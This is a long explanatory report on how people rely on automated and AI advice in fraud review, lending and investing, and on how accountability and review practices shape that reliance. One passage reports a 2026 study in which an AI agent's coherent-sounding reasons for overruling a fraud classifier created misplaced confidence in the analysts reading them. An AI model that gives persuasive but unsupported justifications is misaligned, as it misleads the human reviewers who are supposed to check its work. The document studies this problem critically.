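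The clearest sign that the analysts trusted the score is that they asked for less help when they had it. They escalated 5.9% of cases without the score and 2.2% with it, and the share of decisions they felt sure about doubled from 12% to 24%. Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes for each escalated case, so the drop in escalations would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction. In the first experiment, however, the analysts agreed with each other less often once they had the score, which one wouldn't expect if they were all simply following it. But only about 25 transactions at each stage went to all three analysts.

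Practice could also explain much of this, because in both experiments the analysts worked without the score first and had more experience by the time they saw it. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession.

A score is also less useful in the review queue than its overall accuracy suggests. The software has already handled the clear cases, and the remaining payments have scores in a narrow range. An analyst who has learned to distrust these scores may be right, even if the model works very well on the payments she never sees.

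### Explanations add confidence

The explanations in the second experiment slowed the analysts down and didn't improve their decisions, but the analysts felt sure more often, in 27% to 36% of cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried explanations built from random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts rated these lower but made about equally good decisions with them as with the real ones.

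In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) got a similar result with 159 participants who knew some machine learning but weren't fraud analysts. In the first of two experiments, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that a person had a high income. The students were right 61% of the time with an explanation and 59% without. They mentioned the model's confidence score as evidence more often than anything except the facts of the case.

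The same researchers tried another approach with four fraud analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. Their tool shows similar past cases and whether each turned out to be fraud. The analysts rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7, but the researchers tested its effect on accuracy only with simulated users.

Language models can write much more persuasive explanations. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent could reach a different verdict from a fraud classifier and explain why. The study concluded that the agent's coherent reasons created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement. An analyst who trusted the agent because it sounded sensible could easily be misled.

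### Better alerts, or more agreeable analysts?

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool in live use at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The tool looks for money mules, people whose accounts move the proceeds of fraud, rather than checking card payments. A model scores each customer, and a language model turns the ten facts that most influenced the score into a short written explanation.

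Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts as real mules, or about 129. With the new system, they confirmed 89% of 302 monthly alerts, or about 269. False alarms fell from about 82 a month to about 33.

Most of this large improvement is probably real, since the old rules used fixed limits on single facts and the new model combines 280 facts. But an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it. If a fluent explanation makes analysts more willing to agree, the confirmation rate goes up even if the alerts are no better. The bank also uses confirmed cases to retrain the model, so the model may learn to repeat the analysts' mistakes. OCBC could test for this by hiding the score and explanation from some analysts and comparing their verdicts with those of analysts who see both.

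PYMNTS's *Why AI Is MIA In Most FI Fraud Departments* reports that 63.6% of fraud specialists at US financial institutions consider AI effective against payment fraud. PYMNTS produced the survey jointly with Brighterion, which sells AI for this purpose. Surveys can't replace measurements of reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance, which *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) recommends that developers report separately.

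### Sending each case to the right person

A bank can have software estimate who is most likely to be right about each case, instead of asking analysts to judge when the software is right. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) use one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to estimate each analyst's chance of judging a given alert correctly. A third program then assigns the alerts to minimize the team's costly mistakes without giving anyone more work than they can handle.

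The workload limit changes which reviewer should get which alert. Say Ana has a 90% chance of being right about one alert and an 88% chance on another, but has time for only one. Ben's chances are 85% and 60%. Ana is better at both, but she should take the second, because Ben is almost as good as she is on the first.

This method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other ways of assigning cases. But the nine analysts were simulated, and the cases were applications to open bank accounts, not card payments. *FiFAR* (2023) also gives researchers decisions from 50 simulated analysts, because large collections of real decisions aren't available.

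Real analysts get tired and fall behind. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the risk of human error as rising with fatigue, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for the time a case spends waiting for an expert. A bank would also have to know which of an analyst's past decisions were right, and it often can't find out for payments she declined.

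### What cardholders accept

There is little direct evidence about cardholders either. Mills found that one in five UK adults is open to AI making decisions for them, but the finding covers financial choices in general. Someone may like the idea of software that stops fraud and still be angry when it declines their card at a restaurant.

Customers' behavior after a wrong refusal would be better evidence. The retailer's estimates of lost sales and lost customers cover only one company, and they don't show whether customers left because software made the decision or because they couldn't pay.

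### Accusations without a reviewer in Michigan

A Michigan case involving unemployment benefits, not credit, shows what can happen when nobody reviews the alerts. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. In October 2013 the agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently.

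Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions, and that it had automatically imposed large fines. By August 2015, the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) says that an initial state review of these cases found a 93% error rate.

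InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* is more precise, applying the 93% only to findings that no person had reviewed. It also reports that the state had so far confirmed more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings as false. Both figures could be right if roughly 22,000 of the findings had no human review.

An error rate of 93% would be normal for a fraud filter. In the card example, 92% of alerts are false. The software is still useful because an analyst checks the alerts before anyone loses money, whereas Michigan treated similar output as a final decision.

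Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had seized people's property without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused, of whom about 8,100 were eligible for a share of the settlement. That comes to roughly $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

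## Do investors follow automated advice about stocks?

Loan officers and fraud analysts use these systems for an employer, whereas most investors who take automated advice are risking their own savings. These investors have a strong reason to care whether the advice is good, but it is hard for them to tell because their returns also depend on luck.

### Three different choices

Studies of investors often fail to distinguish between three choices. An investor can weigh a forecast, such as a prediction that a share will reach $60, against other information. She can accept a recommended portfolio, and with it someone else's view of how much risk suits her. Or she can let the software trade for her, so that it makes the decisions instead of advising on them. Many people would happily read a program's forecast but would never give the program access to their account.

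What makes an investor better off also depends on the choice. A forecast helps if it makes her own prediction more accurate. A portfolio helps if it gives her more return for the same risk, or a level of risk that better fits her plans. Handing over control helps if the results, after fees, are better than she would have achieved alone.

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, gave two groups identical predictions of stock prices. They told one group that the predictions came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. People preferred the advice attributed to the human expert, and since the predictions were the same, the preference must have come from the label. Ignoring the statistical advice would do harm only if the predictions were accurate.

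### Two American surveys that disagree

Packin (2020), in *Consumer Finance and AI*, reached the opposite conclusion about recommendations. She asked 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to imagine investing part of their savings in the stock market. Half read that a stockbroker had recommended the investment, and half that an automated advisor had. Those with the automated advisor were more confident that they had received the best recommendation possible. After Packin told everyone that the investment had fallen by 30%, they were also more willing than those with the stockbroker to use the same service again.

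In *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, Verdickt reports on a larger survey in which Americans imagined getting stock-market advice from human experts, AI, or humans working with AI. They were generally less likely to follow the advice if they knew AI was involved.

| | Packin | Verdickt |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 online task workers in the US | 3,600 people in the US |
| Human source | "Reputable stockbroker" | Human experts |
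| Automated source | "Reputable online automated investment advisor" | AI, sometimes with its method named |
| What they rated | Confidence in the recommendation, willingness to use the service again | Willingness to follow the advice |
| Real money at stake | None | None |

Stakes don't explain the disagreement between the two surveys, because participants in neither had anything at stake. Packin also found the same preference whether people imagined investing 15% or 60% of their savings.

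The wording is a more likely explanation. "Expert" is a term of praise, while "stockbroker" suggests a salesperson, and Packin cites polls in which bankers and business executives rank far below nurses and teachers for trust. Dislike of brokers may have influenced her respondents more than a liking for algorithms. An "automated investment advisor" also sounds like an established service. In Verdickt's survey, people trusted AI more when it used "ordinary least squares", a basic statistical technique, than when it used "deep learning".

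The results probably also depend on who was sampled. Packin acknowledges that people who earn money through an online platform may trust algorithms more than the public does. Verdickt found that people who knew more about AI were 10.1% more willing to listen to its advice. Women and supporters of the Democratic Party were also more open to it, by just over 7% each.

Packin's conclusions go well beyond what she asked. She warns of "the death of the second opinion", but she didn't ask anyone whether they would seek one. A 30% fall may not be the advisor's mistake, so people who would go back to the service may not be forgiving an error. With 800 respondents, even a fairly small preference can be statistically significant.

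Both surveys measure what people say about imaginary advice, so neither shows whether following it would have made them better off.

### Bankers, AI and ten loans

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether investors follow automated advice, using customers of a German savings bank and some real money. The investments were personal loans to strangers instead of shares. The researchers first produced the advice and then gave it to the customers.

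The researchers trained a neural network on just over a million past loans from a lending website. It used seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default on 73% of the loans it hadn't seen. It recommended investing whenever the expected payoff was higher than the value of keeping the money.

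Next, 27 of the bank's bankers judged ten loans each. For each loan, they rated the risk and said whether to invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and made their final decision. The researchers picked two of each banker's decisions at random and paid the banker €10 for each correct recommendation among them.

The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures imply that bankers were right a little under half the time when they disagreed with the AI. Giving them the final say therefore changed many recommendations but had little detectable effect on accuracy. With only 27 bankers, the study could have missed a modest loss or gain.

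In the autumn of 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they first decided without advice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three sources of advice: the AI alone, a banker working with the AI, or a banker who also used the AI, though customers weren't told this. Customers saw the advice and decided again. At least one in ten would receive the actual outcome of one of their decisions.

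Every customer in a group saw the same advice. The researchers used the bankers' most common recommendation for each loan as the banker's advice, but told customers that it came from one banker. A majority view can be better than a typical banker's, so this could have given the human advice an advantage. But the AI's advice and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans.

The researchers measured advice-taking by whether a customer's final decision matched the recommendation, and allowed for whether the customer had already agreed with it. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised the share of matching decisions by an estimated 15.5 percentage points. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and wasn't statistically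 significant for safer ones.

Customers who thought the advice came only from a banker followed it about as closely as those who knew that AI had helped. So the idea of two advisors checking each other doesn't seem to be why customers followed the advice.

### Why a banker made the advice more persuasive

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in an online experiment with 87 usable participants. The researchers gave everyone the same advice on the same ten loans and said it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it more, by about 7 points, when a banker had worked with the AI, even though they had guessed beforehand that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often.

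The researchers attribute this to emotional trust, meaning that people feel more comfortable relying on a person, especially when unsure. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. It comes from two questionnaire items answered by 87 people, after the researchers dropped a third item as ambiguous.

The result fits Verdickt's survey better than Packin's, because people at the bank also leaned towards the human. Adding a human to the AI won them over. Unlike the people in Verdickt's survey, who were put off when AI was added to a human advisor, they didn't seem to mind that the human had used AI.

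### What happened to the customers' money

Yang and colleagues estimated that customers who received the banker's advice had a final payoff 45% higher than those advised by the AI alone. Nearly all of the increase came from the riskier loans.

That figure is easy to misread, because the researchers analysed the logarithm of the payoff (plus one euro). On this scale, falling from €100 to nothing counts for far more than rising from €100 to €120. Suppose, for simplicity, that an investor either keeps the €100 or loses all of it. If 20 of 100 decisions in the AI group end in a loss, the average payoff is €80. If only 12 of 100 do so in the banker group, it is €88, which is 10% more money. On the researchers' scale, the same improvement is

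e^(0.08 × ln 101) − 1 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reported increase could correspond to a much smaller gain in euros.

The gain is plausible, because the advice was right more often than not and customers with a banker followed it more. But they followed it more because the banker reassured them, not because the advice was better. If the bank's advice had been wrong on seven loans out of ten, the same reassurance would have cost them money. Yang and colleagues also give this warning. Their study had no group that received only human advice, so it can't show whether customers would do as well with a banker who had never seen the AI's ratings.

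### Do investors notice bad advice?

The Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates investment in the Canadian province, wanted to know whether people can tell sound advice from unsound. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, ran an experiment for the commission with 7,771 Canadians in two rounds, which it describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024).

Participants divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash. A questionnaire sorted them into conservative, balanced and growth investors. Most then received a suggestion from a person called Alex, from Alex using an AI tool, or from an AI tool called Kai. Some suggestions followed standard principles, and others plainly broke them, such as a suggestion that a conservative investor put 75% into shares.

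People stayed closest to the suggestions from Alex with the AI tool. They deviated from these 8.9% less than from Alex's own suggestions, but the difference did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons (p = 0.037, against 0.0125). People followed the AI and the human about equally closely. This finding differs from both American surveys and is perhaps more useful, because participants had an actual suggestion in front of them when they chose.

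In the second round, people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones, whether the source was human, AI or both. The first round suggests that they may have been following advice close to what they would have chosen anyway. In that round, they stuck more closely to the unsound suggestions, by 14.5%. Those suggestions put 20% into cash, which the researchers considered far too much, while the sound ones put in 5%. The researchers later added a group that received no advice, and its members also put about 20% into cash.

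Much of the apparent obedience in the first round was therefore coincidence. A growth investor who already meant to choose 50% shares, 30% fixed income and 20% cash would have matched the unsound suggestion without being influenced by it. The 74% may also be partly coincidence, because people may already have wanted something closer to the sound portfolios. The experiment didn't ask people for their choices before giving the advice, so it can't separate those who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it.

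It also didn't pay anyone based on how the investments performed. "Sound" here means in line with accepted principles, which is a reasonable standard for a long-term saver but doesn't measure what anyone gained by following the advice.

### Two language models, two pensions

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products before showing them a portfolio recommended by an AI. Participants could then revise their choices. They were aged 35 to 55 and choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how the portfolio performed in a simulation.

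The recommendations came from two OpenAI models of early 2024. Given the same table of returns and risks, GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the pension into high-risk products and GPT-4o put in 20%. Each model's answers also varied. The researchers asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o 16 times. A saver who asked one of these models the same question twice could have received quite different advice.

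After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards it, typically about halfway. The average weight of advice was 0.41 when people who changed nothing were counted as zero.

People were randomly assigned one of two recommendations, which gives a better measure of influence. One recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the other, and the group that received it ended up with 13.7 points more in those products, or about 34% of the difference in advice. Across all eleven products, the figure was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

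To judge whether the advice improved the portfolios, Choi and colleagues used the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe investment) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Hearing from the model that gave aggressive advice led people to take more risk. Their expected returns were 1.2 points higher than the other group's, and the standard deviation, which measures how much returns vary, was 2.1 points higher. The two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure reward per unit of risk, didn't differ detectably.

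Participants' Sharpe ratios did improve slightly on average compared with those of their own first choices. But this calculation assumes that the eleven products rise and fall independently. Many investments fall together in a bad year, and when the researchers assumed a modest correlation of 0.2 between the products, the improvement disappeared.

More risk could still be right for a 36-year-old with a secure job and wrong for someone about to retire. Everyone in a group got the same recommendation, so the advice couldn't take such differences into account.

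Some participants were overconfident in their own choices. About 27% said that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved their portfolios 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Participants answered this question after making their decision, so some may have been justifying it.

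### Liking a chatbot that gives worse advice

A conversation lets an advisor tailor its recommendation. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* with 64 participants, 60 of whom provided usable data. Each played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them, one at a time. The participants then ranked the stocks.

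A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited each investor. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. If two rankings of four stocks differ only in the order of two adjacent stocks, the correlation is 0.8.

Participants compared two versions of the chatbot. Some tried it with and without the preferences from the interview, and others tried two personalities that both used them. The last two columns show average ratings out of 7.

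| Version of the chatbot | Match with expert's ranking | Comfortable relying on it | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preferences | 0.11 | 5.10 | 5.31 |
| With preferences | 0.31 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| Conscientious personality | 0.26 | 5.04 | 4.89 |
| Extroverted personality | 0.12 | 5.15 | 5.46 |

People ranked the stocks better with a chatbot that knew their preferences, but they didn't feel significantly more comfortable relying on it. They were significantly more willing to use the extroverted chatbot than the conscientious one, even though they ranked the stocks worse with it. With about 30 people in each comparison, the difference in rankings between these two may be due to chance. Still, the ratings contain no evidence that participants could tell which chatbot was helping them more.

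The chatbot's weak point was the interview, in which it identified 70% of the investors' preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert. With the description of a risk-taking investor, it identified only 53%, about what guessing would give. Participants' rankings matched the expert's fairly well (0.48) when the interview with the standard chatbot went well, but tended towards the reverse order (−0.23) when it went badly.

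Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a badly informed chatbot steers people towards unsuitable stocks. That may be right, but they didn't randomly assign people to good and bad interviews. Someone who confuses growth stocks with value stocks will mislead the chatbot and would probably also rank the stocks badly without it.

The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even in 2024. Current models would very likely conduct a better interview, but that wouldn't make users better at judging the advice. The participants were acting out someone else's preferences, and a real saver might notice more quickly that a stock didn't suit her. The study defined success as suitability, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have made money.

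### Letting the software trade

Automated portfolio services, often called robo-advisors, choose investments for a customer and adjust them over time. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, Canadians have used them since 2014, and Canadian regulators require a person to oversee the algorithms' investment decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia appear to allow similar services with little or no human involvement. An investor can also hand over control by buying a fund that an AI manages.

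What people say about delegating financial tasks to an AI may not match what they would do. In *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, 127 participants in Austria watched a two-minute video about a fictional banking assistant. In one version, it offered to manage savings and other tasks at the user's request, and in the other it would do so on its own. The two groups reported similar trust and similar willingness to use it, but the study was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized difference. Nobody had to connect a bank account either, and people might react very differently when an assistant moves their own money.

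Experiments that pay people for good results are closer to real decisions. In experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Packin describes, participants earned more for accurate forecasts and could either forecast themselves or let an algorithm do it. Most of those who hadn't seen the algorithm's earlier results chose the algorithm. Among those who had, aversion to the algorithm cost them money whenever it was the better forecaster. In a later experiment, people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

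Those participants handed over a forecasting task, not their savings. If investors behave the same way, a service could attract more of them by letting them make small changes to the portfolio. It might also lose customers after a bad year that the algorithm didn't cause, which would hurt those who sell when prices are lowest and then manage their money less well than the service would.

Records from actual services are more encouraging about returns. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rossi and Utkus, who found that robo-advice improved diversification (spreading money across investments) and risk-adjusted performance. Investors who had been poorly diversified gained most. This is plausible because software can diversify a portfolio without predicting which shares will rise. In employee savings plans, Bianchi and Brière found that robo-advice led people to pay more attention to their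 investments and trade more. Extra trading can help if it restores a portfolio to its intended balance, but it can also add costs.

These benefits may not extend to every service or every customer. People who sign up may differ from those who don't. A firm can also design its software to favour its own interests, and the Ontario Securities Commission says this risk is greater when the tools are complex and hard to explain. For example, a service could spread a customer's savings sensibly across several funds but choose the funds that pay the firm the highest fees.

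## Does making people accountable improve how they use these systems?

If loan officers follow a bad score, or a firm's software steers savers into expensive funds, an obvious remedy is to hold someone accountable. A lender can require officers to defend their decisions to a manager, and a law can require the lender to defend them to the customer. Accountability differs slightly from responsibility. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being prepared to explain what one did. A loan officer is responsible for reading the file even if nobody will ever ask her about it.

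### Accountable students and accountable pilots

In the best-known experiment on this, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task and an aid that sometimes failed. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias and, as Wilkins notes, made fewer omission and commission errors. In the researchers' other work, telling students to verify the aid's messages did not reduce omission errors. Someone who expects to answer for the whole flight has a reason to check the gauges even when no message appears.

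*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters held pilots accountable, their performance did not change significantly. The difference among pilots appeared only when the researchers compared them by how accountable they said they had felt.

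That comparison is only a correlation, because nobody assigned pilots at random to feel accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable. Suppose 10 of 30 pilots are careful and check 90% of the aid's messages, while the other 20 check 50%. Eight of the careful pilots and four of the others say they felt accountable. Those 12 check 77% of messages on average and the remaining 18 check 54%, even though feeling accountable has no effect on anyone in this example. Checking could also have led to the reports of accountability, if pilots who remembered checking concluded that they must have felt accountable.

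Perhaps the imposed accountability had little effect because pilots already answer to an airline, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to no one. If so, results from the student experiments overstate what a bank would gain from imposing accountability, because loan officers already answer to managers.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that weren't there. A manager who asks a loan officer why she approved an application may therefore get an honest but false account. A record of which documents she opened would be more reliable.

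Wilkins tested whether accountability requires a supervisor in the room. In his study, 40 participants shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and the partner's scores, but not in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview apparently changed what people did but not how accountable they felt. With 40 people and 11 outcomes, some of these differences could be due to chance.

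### Telling people they are responsible

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two instructions that an employer could easily add to a training course. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as hiring managers. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's own pages.

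One group received only a description of the dashboard. A second group also learned how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information. The third group learned that European law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

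| | Description only | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors significantly increased some kinds of checking, but the message about responsibility did not, even though it made the third group feel more responsible than the others. This fits the earlier flight experiment in which only students who had learned about particular errors became noticeably better at resisting wrong directives. Telling people they are responsible gives them a reason to check but no information about which errors to look for.

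Neither instruction improved the choices. People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The task also left little room for improvement, because participants with only the basic description already got more than four out of five right. People who received the warning rated their decisions higher than those who didn't, even though their choices were no better, so a bank that judged such training by asking staff how well they were doing would wrongly conclude that it worked.

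These students faced no real consequences for a bad choice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the effect of consequences without also questioning participants. They asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong about half the time. Some workers received a fixed payment. Others lost part of a bonus for each mistake, either $0.80 of a possible $2 or $0.10 of a possible $1.

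Workers with high stakes were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Workers with low stakes were less likely than those on fixed pay to stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves how people use advice, but the effects were very small. Workers with money at stake were right 49% of the time, compared with 48% for the rest. A penalty for mistakes doesn't give people the ability to tell good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith also mention a survey of business managers in which the pressure of responsibility made people's use of AI advice less appropriate.

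### When somebody reviews how much you use the AI

A manager worried about over-reliance might track how often each officer follows the software. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, shows what can go wrong. He asked 220 people to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. Their only bonus depended on whether their final answer for one randomly chosen image was right.

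Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. He could not punish or reward them for this.

When the AI disagreed with them, people who expected no review switched to its answer 79% of the time. Those who expected a review switched 6.9 percentage points less often, to avoid a slightly awkward conversation with a stranger. They got fewer images right and earned less money on average.

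Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, repeated the test with freelancers he had hired for what they thought was an ordinary job. A human resources specialist scored their work, and those with better scores were more likely to get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were, and for some of them, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

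| | Video call | Freelance job |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 220 | 449 |
| Could the review affect their income? | No | Yes |
| Images on which they switched, AI use private | 44.0% | 30.5% |
| Images on which they switched, AI use visible | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy, AI use private | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Final accuracy, AI use visible | 78.2% | 76.4% |

In the first experiment, people made 4.5 fewer switches and gave 2.7 fewer right answers per 100 images, so they lost about six right answers for every ten additional recommendations they rejected. The freelancers spent two seconds longer on their first answers when their AI use was visible, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing when to switch.

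All the freelancers were accountable for their accuracy, so this experiment isolates the effect of also showing the reviewer their AI use. It also helps explain why accountability helped in the flight simulator but hurt here. The students answered for their results, while the freelancers also had to worry about how they had reached theirs. It didn't help that they knew the specialist had instructions to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI, or that they were told she already knew about their good track records.

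Almog found evidence of what worried the freelancers by letting them choose one quality to emphasise in public feedback on their work. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement when the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI.

Both experiments used an AI that was much better than people at the task. In the first, people working without it were right only 47% of the time. If the AI had been bad, the same reluctance to rely on it would have improved people's results, even though they would have been no more thoughtful.

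### The safest choice for the officer

Almog's model of the freelancers' decision also applies to lending. Say κ is the probability that the recommendation is right, and *p* is the officer's confidence in her own answer when the two disagree. If only her accuracy matters, she should follow the recommendation whenever *p* < κ. If her manager thinks less of her for relying on the software, she will do best for herself by following it only when

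*p* < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty she expects, measured in accuracy.

Almog rehired freelancers and had them rate each other to estimate how people apply this penalty. They marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer, which makes λ about a third. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a worker who expects that penalty should follow the AI only when her confidence in her answer is below about 52%. When it is between 52% and 85%, she will keep her answer even though she thinks the AI's is more likely to be right.

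A manager can just as easily create the opposite problem by making an officer write a page to justify each override but nothing when she follows the score. This penalizes overriding, so she will follow the score even when she is somewhat more confident in her own answer.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that scrutiny can lead people to rely more on an algorithm. Participants estimated the value of a house, received advice from either an estate agent or an algorithm, and revised their estimate. Some were deciding whether to sell the house, and others were reporting its value on a business loan application, where an outsider would examine the figure. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. In a further experiment,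 people favoured the algorithm more when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate, which may explain the difference.

A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on the human adviser in both situations. It increased reliance on the algorithm less when people were filling in the loan application, perhaps because they expected the lender to notice that the rate wasn't perfect. The two situations differ in more than scrutiny, so accountability may not explain the whole difference. The experiment does show that people who expect an audience consider whether their choices will look defensible.

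A psychology review that Wilkins cites found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who will judge them. This makes sense, because an officer who knows that her manager dislikes overrides can avoid them, while one who doesn't know what her manager thinks has to prepare for any question. But Wilkins points out that people at work usually know exactly who will judge them.

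The effect on a loan officer therefore probably depends on what her manager examines:

| What the manager reviews | The officer's safest choice | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for overrides only | Follow the score | Over-reliance |
| How often she follows the score | Override it now and then | Under-reliance |
| Defaults on loans she approved | Refuse doubtful applicants | Good applicants lose out |
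| What she checked before deciding | Open the relevant documents | Slower decisions |

These are predictions, and a lender could test them by randomly assigning officers to different kinds of review. The last of the four looks best to me because officers can always do what it requires, even when they can't predict the future correctly. They could still fall into the habit of opening documents without reading them. Combining measures doesn't remove the difficulty. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging officers on defaults as well as approvals, and some of their decisions got worse.

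### What an American lender must tell a rejected applicant

The law adds reviewers from outside the firm. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, and "You didn't reach the required score" isn't enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender that uses a complicated model has to be able to trace a refusal to a specific reason, such as three late payments.

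This makes the lender accountable to the applicant, who is the person most likely to notice a factual mistake. If the stated reason is low income and the lender has recorded half her salary, she can send a payslip. If the reason is that she has opened too many accounts recently, she can confirm the number but can't check whether it predicts default. The rule also doesn't require a person to review the refusal.

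Colorado will go further. From 1 January, banks there must clearly disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). When AI denies a loan or a new account, they must show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct inaccuracies. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's definition of financial services also covers loan servicing and debt collection.

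Accurate data can still lead to an unfair refusal. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. One refusal letter can't reveal a proxy, because finding one requires comparing many applicants. An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained her rental history.

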